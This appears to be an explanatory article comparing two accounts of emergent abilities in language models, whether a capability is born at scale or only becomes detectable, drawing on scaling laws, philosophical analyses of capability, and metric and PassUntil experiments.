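# Capability birth versus resolution: two accounts of emergence in neural networks and what they predict about smaller models

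## What emergence means here, and the two accounts of it

In research on neural networks, emergence is the appearance in large models of abilities that smaller models of the same kind do not show. The term spread in 2022, when researchers collected dozens of tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and large ones scored well. An ability like this may have come into existence somewhere between the small size and the large one, or the small models may already have had it but used it so rarely that an ordinary test gave a score of zero. The difference matters because researchers often study small models to learn what larger ones will do, and they cannot study an ability in a model that lacks it.

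### From next-token probabilities to a test score

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It receives a passage cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. People give the model a task by writing an unfinished passage, called a prompt, for it to continue. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a Stanford HAI article for lay readers, gives the example of a sentence that promises the Swahili translation of "artificial intelligence" and breaks off before giving it. A model that assigns high probability to the right words at that point can translate, whether or not anyone trained it to.

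The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities. They start out random, and training automatically adjusts them to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. The training loss measures how well the model predicts those tokens. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A probability of 0.5 contributes a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 contributes 4.6.

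Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, scale being the size of a training effort in parameters, training data or compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them transformers, the design behind most current language models. Where neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, a simple power law described the loss on text held back from training:

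$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar formulas hold for data and compute, and some of the trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. However, a smooth trend does not guarantee an exact forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted a later, widely used loss formula only to low-compute training runs, and the formula's predictions for higher-compute runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

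A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The model produces each answer token by token, either sampling each token according to its probabilities or always taking the most probable one. Under an exact-match rule every token has to be right, so answering 674 to 417 + 256, when the correct answer is 673, scores zero, just as a string of nonsense would.

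Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, treat such a test as a measurement of a model's success rate, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. They use "resolution" to mean the smallest difference in success rate that a test can detect. On a test of 100 questions with one sampled answer to each, a model with a success rate of one in 10,000 will score zero about 99 times out of 100, so the test usually can't distinguish it from a model that can never succeed.

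### Runs, checkpoints and internal states

A score describes only a model's output, so researchers also compare training runs and look inside the network to find out what a small model has or lacks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides examples of most of the tools they use. It studied Pythia, a family of language models built for research, at five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. One task was plain repetition. The prompt contains a string that begins with 1 and ends with 9, then repeats the string but stops after the 8, so the correct next token is 9.

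Every training run involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, and Baherwani and colleagues had ten runs with different starting values at each model size. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, close together at first and then 1,000 training steps apart up to step 143,000, so a researcher can give the same network the repetition prompt at many points in training and see when the 9 first becomes its most probable answer.

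As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, can hold information about the token and its context. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then draws information from them in proportion to those weights. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern. Two patterns together solve the repetition task. A previous-token head attends to the token one step back, so the activations at the first 9 record that an 8 preceded it. At the final 8, a copy head uses that record to draw information from the 9 and raises the probability that 9 comes next.

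A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations, for instance whether a noun names the one who acts or the one acted upon. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information in some form, though the model may not use it. Patching tests whether the model uses what it computes. Baherwani and colleagues recorded a head's attention pattern at the first checkpoint that solved the task, ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint with that pattern forced in, and checked whether the probability of the 9 went up. If it did, the missing pattern was part of the reason the earlier checkpoint failed.

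### The definition of 2022 and two early examples

Most later work cites the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of published results by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that, on a plot of performance against scale, scores stay near random up to some threshold, then rise to well above random. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend of the small models.

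*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the survey's argument depends on both. Taken literally, the definition would cover any skill that builds up gradually until somebody notices it, just as professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five. The wording nevertheless persists in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces emergent abilities as capabilities that smaller models do not have and that appear suddenly past a threshold.

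The standard examples come from the language models of 2020 and 2021. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) presents several of them together. GPT-3, a series of models from OpenAI, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time at every size below 6 billion parameters, 8% of the time at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, every one of DeepMind's Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%.

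From 6 billion to 175 billion parameters, accuracy at addition rose at least eightyfold, while the loss is estimated to fall by roughly a quarter. That estimate extends the formula of Kaplan and colleagues well beyond the model sizes they fitted it to. Ganguli and colleagues compare the contrast between a single task and the loss to the weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

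People have also sometimes concluded more from these numbers than they support. A score of "less than 1%" could come from a model that never adds correctly or from one that does so once in 200 attempts. For Gopher, Ganguli and colleagues quote no score between 6 billion and 280 billion parameters, a gap of more than fortyfold, so the rise may have been steep or gentle anywhere in that range. The threshold also depends on the exact task. Wei and colleagues place it at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3's three-digit addition and subtraction, and at 175 billion for the four- and five-digit versions. They add that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data may bring it out in a smaller model.

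### Two readings of "not present"

The phrase "not present in smaller models" can mean that people tested small models and never saw the ability, or that the ability does not exist in them. Wei and colleagues make both claims. They word their definition in the second sense, but in their discussion they write that the abilities have "thus far only been observed" in sufficiently large models. They also report that on six emergent tasks, the small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores stayed near random. This is hard to explain if the small models had learned nothing relevant to the tasks, but it does not prove that they had the ability.

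In the birth account, the phrase means that a capability is absent below some scale and comes into existence above it. In the resolution account, the phrase describes what tests have shown. Smaller models already have the capability but exercise it too rarely or too weakly for ordinary tests to detect, and added scale raises the success rate until the tests detect it. Neither name is standard, and researchers who hold or lean towards these positions use other words for them.

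Papers often describe emergence as the birth of a capability. Ganguli and colleagues warn of harmful capabilities that may emerge at scale and "will not exist in smaller models". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a philosophical treatment, describes emergent abilities as features "whose existence depends on the computational scales of the model". Baherwani and colleagues also propose what comes into existence, namely attention patterns "without which the model could not solve the task". But their data complicate the idea of a clean size threshold, since some small models learned the repetition task and others of the same size never did.

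Hu and colleagues state the resolution account most plainly. They hold that small models improve steadily at tasks they seem to fail, but that conventional tests lack the resolution to detect the improvement. By sampling an enormous number of answers, they found success rates on the order of one in 100,000. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. That supports the resolution account only in part, because a smooth curve can still start from a true zero. The researchers also don't all fit neatly on one side. Hu and colleagues found some tasks on which performance accelerated with model size in a way their basic law could not fit, and they suspect that several internal circuits for the same task are responsible.

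*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post on the Pythia experiments, combines both accounts in one phrase when it describes capabilities as "barely (or not at all) present in smaller models". "Barely" matches the resolution account, "not at all" matches the birth account, and a score near zero is consistent with either. CSET points out that tests can usually show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) accordingly lists absence from simpler models among the assumptions behind claims of emergence, and judges the evidence for those claims incomplete.

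In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) observe that the dispute has relied almost entirely on benchmark curves. They would rather ask whether an identifiable mechanism inside the network explains an ability, and they note that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested for one. The answer could differ between abilities. For example, three-digit addition could be a case of birth and translation a case of resolution.

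### Three comparisons that often run together

Much of the confusion comes from evidence that compares different pairs of models. The 2022 definition compares a small model with a large one, both at the end of training. These are separate networks that often differ in more than size. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, did better than chance while two larger models, GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion, did not. Differences in training data and design may explain this result, since parameter count cannot. A fair test of either account needs models that differ in scale and as little else as possible.

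Other studies compare an early checkpoint with a late one from the same run. An ability may well form at a particular training step, and evidence of this supports birth in time. But it doesn't show that models below some size never form the ability, because a smaller model might go through the same change later in training or with a more favorable random seed. Some researchers connect training time and model size through the loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) follows scores across intermediate checkpoints and finds that on two exam benchmarks they start to rise once the training loss drops below a certain value. On that view, a large model early in training and a small model at the end of training may have similar losses and therefore similar scores. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) tracks interpretable features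 in the activations across checkpoints and, separately, across model sizes, and reports thresholds in both.

A third body of work compares one model before and after further training, usually fine-tuning, which means continued training on a narrower set of examples. When a small model fails a task but passes after further training, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have created the ability. Wei and colleagues mention that instruction-following at first seemed to need a model of 68 billion parameters, but that another group soon induced similar behaviour in one of 11 billion. This shows that the smaller model could be trained to behave this way, but not whether it already had the ability. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models represent who did what to whom in a sentence, tries to separate existing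 ability from what training adds. It trains a probe on a model whose parameters are left unchanged, fine-tunes the whole model on the same task, and uses the difference between the two results to measure what the fine-tuning had to add.

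## What it takes for a model to have a capability

Whether a small model already has an ability depends partly on what it means to have one. Philosophers have debated what it means for a person to have an ability since at least Hume, and Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one of their answers to language models. On their account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

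### Success when the model "tries"

Someone testing a capability picks the questions and decides which answers count as correct, such as pairs of numbers and their sums for addition. The tester also chooses the wording of the prompt and the method for selecting tokens, which Harding and Sharadin call background conditions. They identify a model by its parameters and architecture (the layout of the network) alone. Changing the prompt therefore changes the conditions but not the model, while further training produces a different model.

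On a simple account, a model can add if, under some background conditions, it reliably gives correct sums. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers assume something like this, and they object that it counts coincidental successes. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right sum, but only by following the instruction. Something similar happens in real tests. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well at judging whether one statement follows from others, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its accuracy fell on examples researchers built to make those rules fail.

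To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin also require that, under some background conditions, the model's output is reliably correct across questions whenever the model is trying to do the task. They say a model is "trying" when an attempt at the task best explains its output, and they don't claim that models have intentions.

One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to alter the question and see whether the output changes. The output should change when the alteration matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when only the wording changes, such as replacing "+" with "plus". A model that is following an instruction to output 57 fails, because its answer doesn't change with the numbers. A model that is trying to add can pass even if it gets the sums wrong.

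The tester then discards the outputs that fail this test and checks how often the rest are correct. If we leave coincidences aside, this splits the success rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tries})$$

Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly make a model more likely to try the intended task. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps, makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

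The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random, with equal probability. It has some chance of producing any answer to any question, yet hardly anyone would say it can do arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin set no general percentage for reliability because the threshold depends on the capability. If the task is producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about. Philosophers of human ability also leave the threshold unspecified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Romy Jaster's "success view", on which a person has an ability if she succeeds in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

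### Competence and performance

A model may fail a test and still have the capability, so the analysis requires only that it succeed under some background conditions. Linguists and cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what someone is capable of, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. An expert who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may misjudge one in a dim room without having lost that expertise. Similarly, an unsuitable prompt can make a language model fail at a task it is capable of doing.

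Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet or ball, has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when nothing prevents her from serving. Likewise, Harding and Sharadin hold that if a company adds a filter that blocks all of a model's harmful outputs, the model keeps its general ability to produce them but can't exercise it in that product. They say the filter has "masked" the ability. In a test, a small model's capability is masked when the model fails because of some other demand, such as an unfamiliar answer format.

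*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, offers a way to measure part of this difference. It lists each task's prerequisites and defines "natural capability" as the success rate on the unmodified task and "intrinsic capability" as the success rate when the tester supplies correct answers to the prerequisites. For example, a model might fail to total the prices on a photographed receipt but succeed when given the prices as text. The failure would then lie in reading the photograph, and a test that used only photographs would understate how well the model adds. The study also supplies false answers to the prerequisites to see whether they lower the success rate below natural capability.

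The resolution account can attribute only some failures to the test. If a better prompt brings a small model up to a large model's success rate, the original test masked a general ability. But if a model tries to add under every prompt anyone has found and still nearly always gets the sum wrong, it seems to lack a general ability to add.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin's proposal derives from the conditional analysis of ability, according to which a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Keith Lehrer, in which someone has a pathological aversion to small red candies. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. The conditional is therefore true of him, but he lacks the ability to take one.

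Harding and Sharadin see a similar problem for models. Developers often train a finished model further on people's ratings of its outputs, partly to stop it producing harmful text. In practice this mostly makes the model less likely to try, since a clever prompt or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin grant that we would want to say it had lost the ability.

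Other counterexamples involve people who have an ability but fail when they try to use it. A good golfer who misses an easy putt presumably has the ability to make it. The reliability requirement handles this case, since one miss doesn't make her unreliable. A harder case is a dancer who dances well except when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. One repair is to ask whether some other action is practically available to her that would lead her to dance if she tried it. For a text model, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring availability by the probability the model gives to outputs that would count as the action. This is useful, but it again requires someone to choose a threshold for how improbable an attempt can be and still count as available.

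Some philosophers define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck, so this approach seems to handle masking better than the conditional analysis does. But Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that the two share some problems.

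The test for trying has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. It can't distinguish between two capabilities that always lead to the same outputs. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input changes the right answer, so the tester can't check whether the model ignores irrelevant changes. When a small model's answers are nearly all wrong and vary from sample to sample, most of those answers will fail the test, leaving the tester few answers from which to judge reliability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that evidence from its internal states may then be more appropriate.

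### Three senses in which a capability can be present

People who argue about emergence use "has the capability" in at least three senses. A model has a capability in the success sense if it sometimes produces a correct answer. Philosophers would call this a simple ability, like being able to roll a six with a fair die. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses a stricter version of the success sense. It counts a problem as feasible for a model only if the probability of a correct solution exceeds zero by a sufficient margin, δ, and it places problems with a negligible probability in a "null set". Results on problems in between vary widely. The margin is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but the right size depends on the question. A coin flip answers a yes-or-no question correctly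 half the time, so a δ of 0.3 would not exclude guessers. On long calculations, the same δ would exclude models that have learned a good deal.

A model has a capability in the mechanism sense when it contains parts that together compute the answer, even if its output rarely shows this. This sense still depends on behaviour, because a researcher has to know what addition looks like in a model's outputs before calling a group of attention heads an addition mechanism. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* takes a similar lesson from neuroscience and recommends starting with a language model's behaviour and the setting in which it occurs.

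In the training sense, a model has a capability if it would succeed after a small amount of further training. Harding and Sharadin accept success after fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the capability, provided the fine-tuning needed very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard a capability is to bring out.

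### Four hard cases

The table applies these senses to four small models that fail an ordinary test. Each cell names the account that the sense supports: "resolution" if the capability counts as already present and "birth" if it counts as absent.

| The small model | Sometimes succeeds | Contains a working mechanism | Would succeed after a little training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random and is sometimes right | Resolution, unless success must beat chance | Birth | Birth |
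| Is right once in 10,000 tries, by the correct method | Resolution | Resolution | Resolution, if training makes the method dependable |
| Encodes the answer in its activations but never uses it | Birth | Depends on whether the mechanism includes the step to the output | Resolution, if training supplies that step |
| Learns the task from 50 examples | Birth | Unknown until someone examines the model before training | Resolution |

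The random guesser shows that the bare success sense is too weak. A standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so if it samples its answers, it has some chance of producing any answer. If that were enough for a capability, the resolution account would be trivially true of every task and every model, even untrained ones. A model's success rate must therefore be above chance to count as evidence for the resolution account.

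A model can sometimes answer correctly and still do no better than chance. Two three-digit numbers have a sum between 200 and 1,998, so a model that had learned only this range and picked from it at random would be right about once in 1,800 tries. A success rate of one in 10,000 would be worse than that. For two ten-digit numbers, the same kind of guess would be right about once in 18 billion tries, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would be good evidence that the model had some method.

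A model that has the correct method for addition could still answer only one prompt in 10,000 correctly, for different reasons. It might get each digit of a ten-digit answer right 40% of the time, independently of the others, so that all ten are right about once in 10,000 prompts. Or it might add perfectly but start adding on only one prompt in 10,000, and write something unrelated after the rest. In terms of the earlier equation, the first model's low success rate comes from failing when it tries, and the second's from rarely trying. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the first model would lack the capability, while the second could have it, subject to their caution about models that seldom try. Their analysis can therefore support the birth account even when a model already has the method, because the method isn't reliable.

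Experiments provide some evidence that a model can have an answer it never uses. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses a study that compared probes with a model's own verdict on whether its answer was true. On one question-answering dataset, the probe scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well correct answers are separated from incorrect ones, while the model's verdict scored 0.74. The researchers also found that a model may encode the correct answer "yet consistently generate an incorrect one". Such evidence needs careful interpretation because a probe can sometimes work out an answer that the model had not computed.

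If the encoded answer is real, naming the capability more exactly resolves part of the disagreement. Harding and Sharadin allow a tester to define success by a model's internal states as well as its outputs. The model could then have the capability to represent the sum but not the capability to state it. The resolution account would be right about representing the sum, and the birth account might be right about stating it if the connection to the output forms only in larger models.

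If the model that learns from 50 examples gets them in its prompt, its parameters stay the same, and success shows that the original model could do the task under better conditions. If it is trained on them, its parameters change. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model that adds unseen pairs correctly after training on 50 can't have memorised the answers from those examples. It may already have had a mechanism for addition, or it may have had simpler parts that the training combined into one. A useful check would be to train the same model on 50 examples of an invented operation of similar difficulty. If it learned that just as fast, its quick progress at addition would be weak evidence that it already knew how to add.

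### Disagreements about words and about facts

Suppose four models of increasing size solve a task 0.01%, 1%, 20% and 90% of the time. A researcher who requires a success rate of at least 50% will say only the largest has the capability, and one who requires 0.5% will say three of them do. They can agree on every measurement and still disagree about when the capability appeared, so this part of the dispute is about what "having a capability" means. The threshold can still matter in practice, since a company that sells a calculator needs a much higher one than a safety team looking for a dangerous behaviour.

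Whether a mechanism exists is a factual question. The smallest model's 0.01% might come from a weak version of the method the largest model uses, or from blind guessing. If the model has a weak version of the method, changing one of the numbers should shift some probability towards the new correct sum, and researchers should be able to find parts of the network responsible for the shift. If it is guessing blindly, there would be no such parts to find, however low anyone set the threshold.

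A capability can be completely absent from a model, partly present, or robustly present. According to the birth account, small models lack it completely, while the resolution account holds that it is partly present in them. Partial presence can take different forms. About 30% of three-digit additions need no carrying out of the units or tens column. A model that had learned only to add column by column, without carrying, would solve all of those and none of the others, scoring about 30%. Another model might get the same score by having a 30% chance on every sum. The first model lacks a piece of the mechanism, while the second may have all the pieces but use them unreliably. The resolution account fits the second model better, but the birth account could still be right about carrying in the first.

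### Emergence as a change of organisation

Some researchers think a jump in test scores has little to do with emergence in the scientific sense. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reserve the word for systems whose parts become organised so that the whole can be described in a new, simpler way. For example, engineers can predict how a fluid flows from bulk quantities such as pressure and volume, without tracking individual molecules. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence of compact internal variables that explain the new ability without referring to individual weights.

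They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold. Adding components may produce a new organisation, or the system may change abruptly into one, as at a phase transition. The system may also use compressed internal representations, find a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, or apply what it learned from one task to others. An abrupt change is not necessary. One candidate they discuss is a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, whose activations represented the board without any increase in scale. They do not call it emergent, because another study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and because there was only weak evidence that the network used the board representation to choose its moves.

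This requirement is independent of the distinction between birth and resolution. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may work only once its last control loop is in place. Its performance then jumps, but they wouldn't call the jump emergent. The program's capability begins at a definite point, so a birth can occur without emergence in their sense. Emergence can also occur without a birth, if a network reorganises gradually while its success rate climbs smoothly from a low level.

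They are also wary because training shapes each parameter of a language model individually. The electrical properties of quartz crystals arise from the way the atoms bond, and nobody selected the crystals for them. Training, however, pushes a network towards the structure already in the text it learns from. If extensive training has in effect programmed a behaviour into the network, they see little reason to call it emergent.

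Havlík takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He argues that these abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and can't be deduced from the behaviour of its individual neurons. Each neuron sums its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. If those functions were linear, the whole network would be equivalent to a single layer and couldn't learn complex patterns. Nonlinearity also makes networks extremely sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can affect training as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. In his view, we can find out what a network will be able to do only by training it.

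Havlík therefore rejects defining emergence by comparing small and large models. If people had built only large models, they would have no small ones for comparison, but the abilities would still have arisen somehow. He makes the same objection to the argument that emergence depends on the choice of metric, since a smoother metric doesn't change whether a network acquired an ability. He also doesn't accept that abilities stop being emergent if they depend on examples in the prompt. At the level of neurons, examples are just more input, and the whole network still produces the response.

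Havlík's criterion is easy to meet, however, so it is a poor guide to what small models lack. A model with 14 million parameters that learns to repeat a string meets it as readily as one with hundreds of billions, because nobody can deduce either model's abilities from its individual neurons. Havlík also doubts that a mechanistic explanation could remove the emergence, because describing each neuron's activity would not let anyone deduce what the whole network can do, but useful explanations don't have to start from single neurons. The previous-token and copy heads that Baherwani and colleagues studied account for the repetition task with two attention patterns, and researchers can check whether a smaller model has them.

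## Low success rates that ordinary tests miss

According to the resolution account, many small models that score zero on a task do get it right now and then. The argument for this has four premises:

1. As scale grows, a model gives steadily more probability to each correct token.
2. Many tests accept an answer only if every token is right, so correct answers stay very rare until the model is right about nearly every token.
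3. A test with a few hundred questions usually records a very rare success as no success at all.
4. A small model's rare correct answers come from a weaker version of the method that larger models use.

Rising token probabilities, strict marking and short tests are enough to explain why a score can stay at zero and then rise sharply. They don't show that the small model had the ability, because its few correct answers might be luck. That conclusion also requires the claim that the small and large models use the same method, which is the hardest of the four claims to test with scores alone.

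### How steady progress becomes a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues show how a smooth curve can produce a jump. They assume that the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ of the correct token, it follows that

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, $p$ rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and that getting one right makes the others no more or less likely to be right. The probability of an exact match is then

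$$P(\text{exact match}) \approx p^{L}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Probability of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the top two rows, the number of wrong tokens falls by a factor of five, while exact matches become about 350 times as common.

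A model with a success rate of 0.001 has about an 82% chance ($0.999^{200}$) of getting nothing right on a test of 200 questions. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If a model family has only two or three large models, a gradual rise between them can also look like a step.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of an answer are not independent. Suppose a model gets all ten tokens right on half the questions and all ten wrong on the rest. It gets half of all tokens right and scores 50% on exact match, but the formula gives 0.1%. The formula also assigns every model, however small, a success rate above zero. It can therefore show that a jump in scores doesn't require the birth of an ability, but it can't rule out that one occurred.

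### Tests on language and image models

To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores rose sharply with size. Performance improved smoothly with size when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the correct answer.

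They also generated more questions and scored the answers by exact match again. Every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, much as $p^L$ predicts. This is better evidence for the resolution account than the change of metric, because even the smallest model got some answers completely right.

However, a model can do better than chance at addition without having a method for adding. A blind guess at the sum of two four-digit numbers is right about once in 18,000 tries, but a model that correctly estimated all but the last two digits and guessed those would be right about once in 100.

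For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities Wei had annotated as emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and one that gave credit on multiple-choice questions only when the correct option had the highest probability. That figure would mean more if we knew how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since popular metrics will account for many of the claims whether or not they give partial credit.

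For a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available. They rescored its outputs on multiple-choice tasks where its scores had jumped, using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities the model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared. They also note that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few apparent jumps could arise by chance.

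They then deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the score rose abruptly. They got a similar effect by giving an image classifier credit only if it labelled several images in a row correctly.

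These experiments prove that a metric can produce an apparent jump, but not that metrics produced the published jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may really appear abruptly, and that their paper doesn't rule out emergence in language models.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu and colleagues object to changing the metric, because a smoother score doesn't explain why exact-match performance, which people usually care about, suddenly improves. They keep the strict marking and measure it more finely, with a procedure they call PassUntil. The tester gives the model a question, samples an answer and checks it immediately. If fewer than $r$ answers have been correct so far, the tester samples again. When the model reaches $r$ correct answers after $K$ tries, the estimated success rate is

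$$\text{PU} = r/K$$

For example, two successes in 40,000 tries give an estimate of 0.00005. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 to save computation, and on most tasks they stop after 100,000 tries.

Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in one correct answer can underestimate a model's success rate, because many questions have several correct answers and a model can write the same answer in different tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary, for instance, allows at least three ways to spell "123".

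The estimate is rough when $r$ is this small. If the true success rate is one in 10,000 and the tester stops at the first success, the estimates will average about nine in 10,000, because an occasional early success gives a very high value. The results are therefore a better guide to the general trend than to any single tiny rate.

To measure the trend, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code and ordinary text. Within each series, the models had similar designs and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. By the same reasoning as for $p^L$, they expected a task's success rate to follow

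$$\text{PU}(N) \approx \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are now positive constants for the task. If this is right, a plot of $\log(-\log \text{PU})$ against $\log N$ is a straight line. They fitted curves to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the largest model's success rate. The most detailed version fits each question separately and uses the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that the small models hardly ever solve.

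| Task | Training data | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Code and text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the error of 0.05%, but that is the best of four results, and the largest model is only 1.6 times the size of the next one down. The prediction for Emoji Movie is still impressive because researchers had often cited this task as an example of emergence, and a test of ordinary length would record a success rate of 0.26% as roughly zero.

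Success rates grew much faster with model size on some problems than on others. The smallest code model solved one HumanEval problem 0.4% of the time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved it 80% of the time. On a harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, the 500-million-parameter model succeeded 0.06% of the time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.8% of the time. Averaging the two problems would hide the early progress on the harder one, because the gains on the easier one are so much larger.

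Hu and colleagues also found that some rare successes were luck. In Emoji Movie, an answer counted as correct if it contained the film's title, and some titles are common words, such as "It". Large and small models did about equally well on these items, so the researchers removed them. On the remaining items, success rose with model size, which luck alone would not explain. But a model could get luckier as it learned to reply with film titles, without getting any better at interpreting the emojis.

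Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks in which a model had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the plot curved where it should have been straight, so improvement sped up with size. They showed mathematically that improvement would slow down on a task made of several steps that each follow the formula, so a multi-step task would not explain the curve. They suspect that one circuit for the task, which improves quickly with size, overtakes another that works better in small models.

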